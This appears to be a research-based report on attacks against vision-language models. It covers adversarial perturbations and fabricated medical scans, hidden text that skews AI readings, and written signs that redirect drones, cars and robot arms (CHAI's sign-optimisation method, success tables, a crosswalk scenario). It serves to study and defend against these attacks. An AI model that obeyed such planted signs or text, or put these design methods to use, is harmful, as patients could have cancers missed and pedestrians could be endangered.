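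*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* also cites insurance fraud and favourable trial results as motives. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) adds fraudulent lawsuits and sabotage by hackers. An intruder could also extort a hospital by threatening to alter its scans. Not all of these motives require the same method.

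| Motive | Attacker | Purpose of the image | Would a perturbation suit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary treatment | Doctor paid per procedure | Get software to approve surgery | Yes, an auditor would still see the patient's own mole |
| Lower costs | Insurer | Hide mild disease that it would have to cover | Yes, if software decides who qualifies |
| Trial results | Drug company | Make a treatment appear to work | Yes, if software measures the tumours |
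| Fraudulent lawsuit | Claimant | Show an injury that never happened | No, a fabricated scan can convince people as well |
| Sabotage | Intruder | Cause wrong diagnoses or destroy trust in records | Seldom, since false scans can also mislead doctors |
| Extortion | Intruder | Make a threat believable | Seldom, since locking the files is simpler |

Perturbations therefore suit insiders committing fraud better than the hackers described in many warnings. The fraud scenarios depend on insurers or regulators trusting software to make decisions, which Finlayson and colleagues described in 2018 as a likely development. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research centre whose members helped write the *Science* article, said adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild". None of the later medical studies discussed here documents a real case either.

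### Fabricated and edited scans

In 2019, Yisroel Mirsky, Tom Mahler, Ilan Shelef and Yuval Elovici demonstrated CT-GAN, a system that could add tumours to CT scans or remove real ones. It used a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images, another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. The rest of the scan still belongs to the patient, so an identity check might not reveal the edit, and a radiologist who checks the model's answer sees the same false evidence.

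Image generators can now produce an X-ray from scratch. In the study that RSNA describes, Mickael Tordjman and colleagues showed 17 radiologists from six countries a total of 264 X-rays, half of them real. The X-rays were split into two sets. ChatGPT made the fakes in one set, which covered several parts of the body, and RoentGen, a generator built for chest X-rays, made the fakes in the other.

The researchers first asked the radiologists to rate the technical quality of the ChatGPT images, without telling them the purpose of the study. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% said without prompting that some of the images were AI-generated. Once the radiologists knew the set contained fakes, they told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers gave the same task to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama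 4 Maverick.

| Source of the fakes | Accuracy of individual radiologists | Accuracy of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 58–92% | 57–85% |
| RoentGen | 62–78% | 52–89% |

GPT-4o did not recognise all of the ChatGPT fakes, even though it had made them. Radiologists with more years of experience were no more accurate than those with fewer, but specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists. The fakes often looked too perfect, with very smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and clean fractures that sometimes crossed only one side of the bone. Better image generators may well remove these clues.

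An accuracy of 75% would be of little use for routine screening. If one X-ray in 1,000 were fake, a radiologist who judged real and fake images equally well would wrongly suspect about 250 of the 999 real X-rays and still have a one-in-four chance of missing the fake. The radiologist's judgment is more useful in a disputed injury claim, where somebody already has reason to suspect a fake and can ask for a second X-ray.

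The study tested whether people and models could recognise fakes, not whether the fakes led to wrong treatment. It also used entirely synthetic X-rays, which a hospital might catch by comparing them with the patient's earlier images, so its results are weaker evidence about real scans with one false tumour added. Tordjman calls synthetic CT and MRI scans the logical next step. His team recommends invisible watermarks and a cryptographic signature, linked to the technologist, that the system attaches when the scanner takes the image. A missing or invalid signature could expose a fabricated file, but an image altered by a patch on the lens would still have a valid signature.

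## Would a doctor or patient notice a manipulated reading?

A doctor probably wouldn't notice hidden text or altered pixels in a scan, but could still notice that the model's answer was wrong if it missed a visible tumour. A patient who uploads the same scan to a chatbot usually can't check the answer. The harm therefore depends largely on who acts on it.

### Who receives the answer

On 23 July 2026, OpenAI opened Health in ChatGPT to adults in the United States. Users can connect their medical records and Apple Health data, which ChatGPT uses in its answers (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health, up from 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. That figure covers all health questions, so it doesn't show how many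 people ask about scans, but some users do upload scans (Goldman, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*, 2026).

OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not for diagnosis or treatment, but its marketing gave a different impression. Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data* describes marketing material in which users asked ChatGPT Health how to examine scans and lab results. Elon Musk went further and urged people to upload their medical data to Grok, his company's chatbot. Futurism reports that users who sent in X-rays and PET scans received invented diagnoses, even though no attacker was involved.

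Doctors have a separate product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI (2026) launched in January with Boston Children's Hospital, Cedars-Sinai and other American hospitals. Staff use it to summarise research and draft letters, but OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, forbid them to analyse medical images with it. The terms don't specifically ban this in the consumer version, so patients can ask ChatGPT about their own X-rays.

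The ban does not stop a doctor from opening an ordinary chatbot in another window. OpenAI says that many clinicians rely on their own tools because their employers are slow to adopt AI. Three days after OpenAI updated its terms, its *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* announced agents that operate healthcare software. An agent that works from screenshots might read text on an open scan even if nobody had asked it to interpret the scan.

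Regulated imaging products are a third group, and most of them are not chatbots. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised 1,430 AI devices between 1995 and 2025, 76% of them in radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Some newer devices use a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks. One such device marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026).

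VLMs that draft whole radiology reports are also moving towards clinical use. The FDA gave one of them, Cognita's chest X-ray model, a breakthrough device designation in March 2026 (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*). Aidoc's First Read received the same designation in June and Harrison.ai's software in November. The designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not permit a company to sell the product. According to Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026), the FDA had authorised none of these tools by June, but radiology practices were already using some of them in approved research studies.

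A radiologist normally approves the draft, but not every regulated product has a human reader. In September, the German company Vara received a European certification that allows its software to report normal breast-screening images in 32 countries without a radiologist looking at them (Blake, 2026, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*).

### How much of an exam score comes from seeing?

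To judge whether a doctor would notice an attack, it helps to know how often models misread unaltered scans. In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026) gave four models 327 questions from the test that Japanese radiologists take after at least five years of training. Each model answered every question twice, once with the images and once with only the text.

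| Model | Text only | Text and images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.3% | 85.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.3% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.5% | 70.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro could answer almost three-quarters of the questions on a radiology exam without seeing the scans. The text of a question often contains many clues to the answer. One question described a woman in her thirties, 13 weeks pregnant, with a suspected ovarian tumour, and offered five possible diagnoses. A model that knows which conditions are likely in such a patient can often choose correctly without the scan.

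Gemini 3 Pro answered 279 questions correctly with images (85.3%) and 243 without them. The net gain of 36 is less than half of the 84 questions it had missed without images, so the 85.3% score doesn't measure how often it reads scans correctly. GPT-5.1's gain of three points was too small to rule out chance.

The models do use the pictures, though. On the 94 usable questions from 2025, Gemini 3 Pro got 83 right with the correct images, 72 with no images and 65 when the researchers swapped in images from a different question. The wrong images misled it, as expected of a model that uses them. But it still answered most of the questions correctly with the wrong images, so a sensible diagnosis is not good evidence that the model has examined the right picture.

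A model can give the correct diagnosis and still misread the image. All four models correctly diagnosed the pregnant woman's mass as an endometriotic cyst, a usually benign growth. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 did not mention a nodule inside it that looked like cancer, and GPT-5.1 placed the cyst on the wrong side of her body. Two radiologists also rated how well the models described the 2025 images. Of the 109 descriptions they rated worst, 47 included an abnormality that wasn't there, and 22 missed the important abnormality.

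Gemini 3 Pro scored 88% on the 2025 questions, higher than all five newly qualified radiologists in the study, who scored between 65% and 83%. That is impressive, but the group was small, and the radiologists reconstructed their answers three months after the exam, redoing any questions whose answers they had forgotten.

### Harder tests than an exam

In November 2026, Liu, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* how five models did on 298 multiple-choice questions. All five did worse on questions with an image than on text-only questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.0% on text questions and 85.9% on image questions, and GPT-5.2 scored 91.0% and 71.7%. The two sets contained different questions, so some of the gap may come from a difference in difficulty.

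The researchers also checked what the models wrote about each picture. They almost always recognised the type of scan and the part of the body. Finding the abnormality was harder, and even Gemini 3 Pro identified it in only 175 of 198 images. Anyone who judges a chatbot by how knowledgeable it sounds could be misled, because a correct opening line about "an axial CT of the abdomen" is weak evidence that the model has seen the lesion.

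Multiple-choice questions also make the task easier by listing the right answer. For *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead asked ten models to propose five diagnoses for each of 720 cases, ranked by likelihood. Radiologists gave each diagnosis up to three points for completeness, and the researchers multiplied those points by a weight that fell from 1.0 for first place to 0.2 for fifth. Each case received the highest of its five weighted scores, so a complete diagnosis in second place earned 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. All ten models averaged less than 1.5 out of a possible 3.

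A CT scan can contain hundreds of slices, and somebody has to find the few that show the disease. When a radiologist chose the slices, the images improved every model's score. When the researchers supplied the whole scan as a video at ten frames a second, all eight models that could process it scored 5% to 31% lower than with the chosen slices. A patient who uploads a full scan, or picks a slice at random, therefore shouldn't expect the accuracy that models achieve on exams. The ten models tested, including GPT-4o and o3, are old, and newer ones may well handle full scans better.

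### Patients with unusual anatomy

Results are worst for people with unusual anatomy. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski et al., 2025) pairs 100 images of rare anatomy, such as hands with six fingers and hearts that point to the right, with 100 ordinary ones. The questions were simple, such as how many kidneys the scan showed.

The 25 models averaged 71% accuracy on images of ordinary anatomy and 28% on images of rare anatomy. GPT-5, which did best on the rare images, fell from 79.9% to 43.9%. Three medical students scored 91.2% on the ordinary images and 83.0% on the rare ones, so the images were not especially hard to read.

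The models often described typical anatomy instead of what the image showed. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are joined. When shown a single fused kidney, models counted two separate ones in 96% of cases. The leading models could answer "Unsure" but did so for only 2.5% of the images of rare anatomy. Warning them that the anatomy might be unusual raised most models' scores by between 4 and 14 points, but they still scored far below the students.

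Nobody had altered these images. A doctor who notices that a model has missed a tumour, or reported two kidneys in a patient who has one, will probably assume it made an ordinary mistake. Errors caused by hidden text look much the same, which helps an attacker. A hospital could correct a manipulated reading without learning that somebody had tampered with the scan, and this may be one reason why nobody has documented a real case.

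### What radiologists did with wrong advice

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily specialists follow a model. The participants were 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, writing the diagnosis in their own words.

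The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group had no AI advice. The other three each saw GPT-4's advice in a different form: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in. Its first choice was wrong in five of the 20 cases with the plain diagnosis, seven with the list, and four with step-by-step reasoning.

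| Form of advice | Change in radiologists' accuracy | How often they gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +5.0 points (may be chance) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | +2.5 points (may be chance) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

The lower figures in the last column are for cases where GPT-4 gave a wrong diagnosis but a sound explanation, and the higher figures are for cases where both were wrong. With step-by-step reasoning, a wrong diagnosis always came with a wrong explanation.

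Spitzer and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives radiologists something to check, while a list of five possibilities makes them less likely to think of a sixth. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears in the table. Each form of advice was wrong for only a few patients, and not always the same ones, so the list's errors may have been more tempting. When the researchers kept only the cases where all three forms were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. They point out that this also removed the cases where the advice differed most. Some radiologists would presumably have made the same mistakes without any advice.

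The broad finding is still worrying. Even in the best groups, experienced specialists gave the model's wrong answer about three times in ten, even though they had the scan in front of them and no time limit. Doctors on a busy night shift are unlikely to do better.

### Does a human in the loop solve the problem?

Keeping a human in the loop means a person reviews the model's answer before anyone acts on it. Suppose hidden text makes a model miss 50 of every 100 cancers. If doctors accept its wrong answers 30% of the time, 15 patients leave with a missed cancer, and if they accept them 80% of the time, 40 do. If the patients rely on the chatbot alone, no one reviews its answers and all 50 cancers are missed.

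These rates are only a guide, since Spitzer's team tested GPT-4's own mistakes rather than an attack. An attack could be easier to catch, because hidden text can make a model label an obvious tumour as healthy, whereas GPT-4 probably made most of its mistakes on difficult cases. An attack could also be harder to catch if, as in the surgical tests, the text distorts both the model's description and its conclusion, because a doctor who checks only the reasoning may find it consistent.

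Doctors can't see the hidden text either, but they can still find a tumour by reading the scan independently, because text that fools a model doesn't hide the tumour from a person. Requiring a doctor's signature doesn't provide this protection if the doctor reads only the model's draft report. If the scan itself is fabricated, even an independent reading may not reveal the manipulation.

A hospital could ask doctors to record their own diagnosis before seeing the model's, but that may lose much of the model's benefit. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions made doctors significantly more accurate, while suggestions that arrived after doctors had formed a view hardly helped. Products that draft reports face the same trade-off, because their main attraction is speed. Cognita's preliminary data showed an 18% improvement in efficiency, and a radiologist who reads every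 X-ray from scratch before opening the draft would probably lose much of that gain. Hall (2026) reports that Aidoc acknowledges the risk of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily, and relies on the radiologist's final approval to control it.

When no radiologist checks the scans that software calls normal, the risk from manipulated images is concentrated in missed cancers. If a manipulated image made software like Vara's call a cancer normal, no radiologist would check that report, whereas a person would still look at a healthy breast wrongly called suspicious. This is a weakness of the workflow, and there is no evidence that anyone has attacked Vara's software or that text in an image would affect it.

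The same asymmetry applies to patients at home. If a chatbot wrongly tells patients they have a tumour, they will probably call a doctor, who can correct the mistake, but they may not call after a false all-clear. Fierce Healthcare reports that a man in Florida has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's recommendations delayed his treatment for a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. His claim is about bad advice, not an attack, but a false all-clear caused by an attack would also do harm by delaying treatment.

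Many patients have a radiologist's report to compare with the chatbot's answer, and that is probably their best protection. They lack that protection if they ask the chatbot before getting the report, or if they turned to it because they couldn't get an appointment. OpenAI says that, in its own tests, its latest models recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should. But Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, cites a study in *Nature Medicine* that found significant limitations in ChatGPT Health. Neither result shows what happens when somebody has tampered with a scan.

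### What medical-device rules cover

In the United States, makers of most radiology AI must notify the FDA before selling it, under a procedure called 510(k). Since 2023, makers of devices that can connect to the internet have also had to submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses and a list of the device's software components. This requirement comes from a general cybersecurity law that does not mention misleading images. An FDA draft guidance from January 2025 lists model evasion, in which an altered input causes a wrong output, among the threats that makers of AI devices should consider, but FDA guidance is not binding.

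The EU's Medical Device Regulation similarly requires makers to manage information security and protect their software against unauthorised access. The EU AI Act treats AI medical devices as high-risk if they need an independent assessment, as most diagnostic software does. Makers of these devices must take appropriate measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes, which would include perturbations and hidden text. They must also design the product so that the people overseeing it stay aware of automation bias.

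The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the start date for these duties for medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028. Under either schedule, they did not yet apply in December 2026.

General chatbots mostly escape these rules, because both US and EU device law depend on what the maker intends the product to do. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* notes that the terms for ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare disclaim any diagnostic purpose and any liability for accuracy. OpenAI probably bans images in its product for doctors to avoid the same rules. US law exempts some software that advises doctors, but not software that analyses medical images or certain signals from medical equipment, and OpenAI's ban covers almost exactly those inputs. Regulators can also consider advertising, so an advertisement that shows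 a user asking about a scan could weaken a company's claim that it does not offer diagnosis.

Since August 2025, the AI Act has placed separate duties, including adversarial testing, on the companies behind the most powerful general models. Those duties concern large-scale risks to society, so they are unlikely to protect an individual patient from a misread X-ray.

American rules could also become looser. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes a request to exempt radiology AI from premarket notification, on the grounds that the process is burdensome and poorly suited to fast-changing software. Makers send the FDA their security plans as part of that notification, so with an exemption the agency would probably no longer check those plans before sale.

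## Can written signs redirect cars, drones and robots?

In experiments, written signs have made VLMs direct a small robotic car towards an obstacle, send simulated drones to dangerous rooftops and change a robot arm's plans. An attacker needs access to the file to alter a medical scan, but may only need to put up a sign to attack a moving machine, because its camera records whatever is in front of it. None of these experiments attacked a commercial robotaxi, which has other sensors and checks around its VLM.

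### Why put a VLM in a machine that moves?

Engineers can write rules for common situations, but not for everything a car might meet. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle. The lane beside it may be clear, so a system that only measures free space could drive past, but a VLM can recognise the fire and prompt the car to turn around. A VLM can also help interpret a police officer's hand signals at a crash.

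VLMs also let people give machines orders in ordinary language, such as asking a drone to find a car that matches a description. NVIDIA, which sells chips and driving software, says its Alpamayo model can generate explanations for a vehicle's actions, so engineers can audit its decisions.

These models have drawbacks even when nobody attacks them. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that writing an answer token by token can take a long and unpredictable time. VLMs also judge positions poorly, and they sometimes overlook objects or report ones that aren't there.

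The effect a misleading sign can have depends on how the machine uses the model. Some machines use a VLM only to describe or identify what the camera sees. Others use it to make a plan, such as which roof to land on, and a conventional controller carries the plan out. A vision-language-action (VLA) model produces the driving decisions or movements itself, which leaves fewer chances to catch a mistake.

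### Which machines use one, and what surrounds it?

Waymo's robotaxis have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. One part of their software combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) for quick reactions. The other, a VLM trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from camera images. Both feed a network that generates the car's path, and the VLM's output includes text and rationales. The full models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller versions to imitate them.

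Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the VLM's contributions "hints" and describes VLMs as too slow for real-time control. A separate safety system checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that risks a collision. Passengers can also talk to a Gemini assistant, but tricking it would not steer the car, because it has no control over the car's movement or route and no access to live driving data (Gangwar, *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration*, 2026).

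NVIDIA runs Alpamayo, a VLA model, alongside a safety-certified system that does its own perception and planning. The new Mercedes-Benz CLA uses NVIDIA's driving software and similarly pairs an AI system with a conventional safety system.

The Chinese carmaker XPENG instead uses a model, VLA 2.0, that turns images directly into driving decisions without first describing the scene in words, which makes it faster. XPENG scheduled the model's release to owners in China for late March 2026 (Monika, *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March*) and plans global delivery from 2027 (XPENG, 2026). It also planned to pilot a robotaxi in 2026 that uses VLA 2.0 and relies on vision alone (S&P Global AutoTechInsight, *Xpeng unveils mass-produced Level 4 robo-taxi built on GX platform in Guangzhou*).

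Leaving out the language step removes the written plan that some attacks try to change. But the model still processes every sign, and a car without lidar has one fewer sensor to check a misleading image against. It is still unclear whether this makes XPENG's cars easier or harder to fool.

There is less evidence of deployment for drones and robots than for cars. Several commercial drone controllers can work with off-the-shelf models, so an operator could add a VLM, but this doesn't show how many have. XPENG says it is extending its driving model beyond passenger cars. The robots and drones in the attack studies were research systems.

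### How CHAI designs a sign

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of signs that redirect machines. The name stands for command hijacking against embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a physical machine. The researchers found that showing the machine a written instruction often isn't enough to redirect it. In one street scene, two different signs telling the car to go failed to change its decision to stop, but one of them worked after the researchers changed its colours and kept the same word.

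CHAI first chooses the words, using a language model to suggest short phrases based on a description of the machine's task. The researchers add each phrase to several pictures in plain, high-contrast lettering and count how often the target model gives the answer they want. They then give the results to the language model, which uses them to suggest more phrases.

A second program then searches for the best combination of phrase and colours. It tries a batch, keeps the most successful, and draws more of the next batch from similar combinations. The goal throughout is to find the sign s that maximises:

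number of pictures i for which M(p, Iᵢ + s) = t

Here M is the model, p its instructions, Iᵢ a picture of the scene, and t the attacker's chosen answer.

An attacker doesn't know the exact angle from which a drone will see a sign, so it helps to design the sign using several pictures. In the landing test, signs that the researchers designed for a single picture succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-4o, but only 48% of the time on new pictures. Signs designed for several pictures at once succeeded 73% of the time on those pictures and 71% of the time on new ones.

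The words and colours both contributed. In the same landing test, signs with well-chosen words in plain colours worked 25.5% of the time, while signs with poorly chosen words in optimised colours worked only 6.3% of the time.

CHAI is a black-box attack, but the researchers assumed that the attacker could test signs on the same model beforehand and knew the instructions its developer had given it. A company can keep those instructions secret, so a real attacker might succeed less often.

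### Four tests on drones and vehicles

In the emergency landing test, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded roof with the sign on it. The driving test used DriveLM, a research system that asks a VLM a series of questions about six camera views and then chooses an action. The researchers added signs to real street photographs and did not test a moving car.

The tracking test used CloudTrack, which searches for an object the operator describes. One program finds possible matches in the drone's video, and a VLM decides which one fits. The sign labelled an ordinary car as the police car the operator wanted to find.

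For the last test, the researchers printed the signs and put a small robotic car behind another one, where the correct command was to stop. They placed each sign on the car in front or beside the route, and varied the lighting and positions.

The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer on pictures the researchers had not used to design the sign. InternVL is a small open model.

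| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone emergency landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving (DriveLM) | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Aerial tracking (CloudTrack) | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Robotic car, sign on car ahead | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robotic car, sign beside route | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

The signs clearly caused GPT-4o's errors, since it almost never gave those answers without them. The evidence for InternVL is weaker. In the driving test, it chose the attacker's action a third of the time with no sign present, and the researchers report margins of about 15 points around each figure, which overlap. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was easier to redirect because it reads text better. If so, improving a model's reading could make it easier to redirect.

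The three tests on drones and street scenes used only a little over a hundred pictures in total. The robotic car's results come from photographs its camera took, so they seem to measure dangerous commands rather than collisions. Both models are also well behind current ones.

A separate landing simulation let the drone act on its decisions. Without a sign, it chose the clear roof every time, but when a sign on a debris-covered roof said that landing there was safe, it flew to that roof in 92% of runs. In the original landing test, the signs still worked on GPT-4o 72% of the time in simulated rain.

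### From a sign to an occupied crosswalk

Suppose a car has stopped at a crosswalk while people walk in front of it. DriveLM prompts the VLM to say what is ahead and whether there are pedestrians, then what the car should do. The model normally answers that the car should brake.

An attacker now stands by the road with a one-word sign telling the car to go. The front camera records the sign along with the pedestrians, and the model's final answer changes from stopping to proceeding. If a controller carried out that command without another check, the car would drive into the people in the crosswalk.

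In a related case, DriveLM identified the pedestrians and other vehicles but still selected a left turn across their path. The reason given in its output was that turning left followed the traffic signal. The robotic car's model produced a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but then treated the sign as "suggesting it is safe to move forward". Better pedestrian detection would not have helped in either case, because the model had already identified the danger. A separate check that stopped the car whenever its path was blocked would probably have prevented the crash.

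### How close does the camera have to be?

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* tested ten older models in two simulators, then put printed signs in front of a real ground vehicle. In the vehicle's navigation tasks, the attacks succeeded 80% to 98% of the time on the six models tested. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's chosen word appeared anywhere in the answer, so an answer that quoted the sign to reject it would also have counted.

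The models followed the sign much more often when it appeared larger. In the simulated city, GPT-4o followed it 92% of the time when the object carrying it filled 13% of the picture, 84% at 5%, and only 8% at 3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 72% at the largest size to zero at 5%. A steep viewing angle also made the models less likely to follow the sign.

The share of the picture that a sign fills falls with the square of its distance from the camera. A sign that fills 13% of the picture from 5 metres away fills only about 3% from 10 metres. At 50 km/h, a car covers the 5 metres between those two points in about a third of a second, which gives a slow VLM little time to read the sign and change the car's plan. A larger sign would be legible from further away. The crosswalk suits an attacker better because the car is already standing still.

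### Is the machine obeying the sign or believing it?

A written sign can give a command, such as telling a car to go, or false information, such as calling a crowded roof safe or an ordinary car a police car. The dermatology tests suggested that a model that refuses commands may still be misled by a false label. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies another attack, in which text in the scene makes a robot's model reason for too long. The delay can be dangerous even if the final decision is correct.

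Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, compared several kinds of note. They photographed a robot arm's workspace, where fruit belonged in a blue basket and vegetables in a green one, and put either one of 20 misleading notes or a harmless note for comparison on the table. Three models then planned the arm's next move in 5,670 trials, but the arm did not move. The results table shows how often the plan matched the attacker's aim, with ranges covering three wordings of the operator's order.

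| Kind of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain label | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule | 0–20% | 0–38% | 0–6% |
| Instruction claiming official authority | 57–80% | 63–80% | 6–13% |
| Contradiction of the operator's order | 20–40% | 23–47% | 5–9% |

The failure of plain labels seems to conflict with CHAI, where false labels were very effective. The difference in tasks probably explains this. The robot arm's operator had already said where the fruit should go, so the robot didn't need a label on the table to determine the destination. In CHAI, the model had to decide which roof was safe or which car belonged to the police, and it could use the false label to decide.

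More detailed orders did not always help. Notes with a new sorting rule never worked when the operator only named the basket, but they sometimes worked when the operator spelled out the whole rule, apparently because the note then had a rule to replace.

Samarakoon and colleagues also separated noticing a note from obeying it. They counted how often each model mentioned the note in its explanation, and how often it then did what the attacker wanted:

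attack success ≈ share of trials that mention the note × share of those that comply

For GPT-4o this gives 0.351 × 0.767 ≈ 27%, for Gemini 0.521 × 0.564 ≈ 29%, and for Qwen 0.242 × 0.207 ≈ 5%. Qwen was safer both because it mentioned the notes less often and because it usually rejected those it did mention. A model can read a note without mentioning it, so the first figure in each product may underestimate how often the model noticed the notes. Still, the models mentioned the note in 99.9% of the successful attacks, which suggests that they seldom followed one without mentioning it in their explanations.

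### What came before CHAI

Researchers first noticed this weakness in programs that only named objects. Goh and colleagues found that CLIP would identify an object as whatever was written on a handwritten label attached to it, and described the model as "reading first, looking later". *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, recounts this history and cites a later test of 99 models in which misleading text lowered accuracy by an average of 26%.

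*Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography* (2024) added deceptive text to traffic scenes, which misled the open models LLaVA, Qwen-VL and VILA. The researchers acknowledged that unpredictable real traffic could make the attacks much less consistent.

SceneTAP, from 2025, used a language model to write text that suited its surroundings and to choose where to put it. The attack still worked when the researchers printed the text and photographed it in real places. However, SceneTAP designed each sign for one known picture and could not improve a failed attempt. When Burbano's team adapted it to their tests on GPT-4o, it succeeded in 6% of landing tests, 56% of driving tests and 77% of tracking tests, compared with 73%, 82% and 92% for CHAI on the same pictures.

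CHAI matters mainly because it designed signs that changed a machine's chosen action and worked from viewpoints the attacker had not seen. UC Santa Cruz (2026) overstated CHAI's novelty when it announced that such attacks had until then been understood as purely digital, since SceneTAP had already worked with printed text.

### Don't people obey false signs too?

If a false sign would fool a careful person, it is unfair to treat the same mistake as a special defect of VLMs. A human driver will probably follow a convincing detour sign, for example. But many of the signs in these experiments would not fool a careful person.

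Few drivers would move into a crowd because a stranger held up a card. They would wonder who the stranger was and why he wanted them to go, and seeing people in front of the car would be enough to stop them. The robotic car's model detected the risk of a collision and still gave the order to proceed. Most workers would also be suspicious of a note on a table that claimed official authority, or would at least ask a supervisor about it.

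An attacker can also test hundreds of signs in private on the same model that a machine uses, and keep those that work. People differ from one another and become wary once they have heard about a trick, but every vehicle in a fleet may run the same software, so a sign that works on one could work on thousands until the company changes the model. The same sign may not work on another company's model. One of Samarakoon's notes succeeded 86% of the time on GPT-4o but 2% on Qwen.

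In CHAI's examples, GPT-4o also followed driving instructions in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. Passers-by who couldn't read such a sign would be less likely to be alarmed by it or report it.

The comparison with people also favours machines in some ways. VLMs don't always follow written instructions, and Gemini explicitly rejected the note in 29.6% of the robot-arm trials where the attack failed. A robotaxi can use lidar to measure the distance to a pedestrian regardless of what is written on a sign, and a separate program can veto its plan, a check that a person driving alone doesn't have.

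Machines cannot ignore every sign, as Chang and colleagues' roadblock example shows. Requiring proof of identity might suit a home robot that takes orders from one family, but a car has to respond to strangers. Burbano's team concludes that the machine must judge whether an instruction is appropriate in the current situation. Human drivers do this constantly, but the tested models often failed to.

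### Has anybody done this outside research?

Written signs have redirected cars, drones and robot arms in experiments, but no such attack is known outside research. The makers don't mention a real case in their accounts of their systems. Autonomous vehicles have struggled with road workers' genuine signs, but those are ordinary errors rather than attacks.

As with misread scans, an attack could pass for an ordinary mistake, especially if the attacker used a removable display and erased the message. But there are few public targets that a sign alone could crash, because Waymo and NVIDIA both describe safety systems that work separately from the VLM.

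A false sign might still disrupt a car like Waymo's. The safety system checks for collisions and illegal manoeuvres, and an unnecessary detour is neither. If a sign caused the VLM to classify the road ahead as closed, the car could turn around safely and legally even though the road was open. Someone who put up several such signs might keep robotaxis out of a street. This would delay passengers without hurting them, and it seems more likely than a car driving into a crowd.

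## Can printed patterns mislead driving models, and do they work on real vehicles?

Printed patterns have misled driving VLMs in simulators and made small robot vehicles crash. On commercial cars, patterns meant to hide a traffic sign nearly always failed, while patterns that a car mistakes for a sign worked well. Those cars used ordinary sign detectors, and no published test has tried a printed pattern on a commercial car driven by a VLM. One advantage of a pattern over a written sign is that people may mistake it for a strange advertisement on a billboard, whereas anyone can read a sign telling cars to go and guess its purpose.

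### What a patch has to survive

An attacker who alters an image file controls the exact pixel values the model receives. A patch gives the attacker less control because it has to be printed and then captured by a camera. The printer can't reproduce every colour, sunlight and shade change how the printed colours look, and a slanted view compresses the pattern. The patch also changes size from frame to frame as the vehicle moves, and it has to work in many of those frames.

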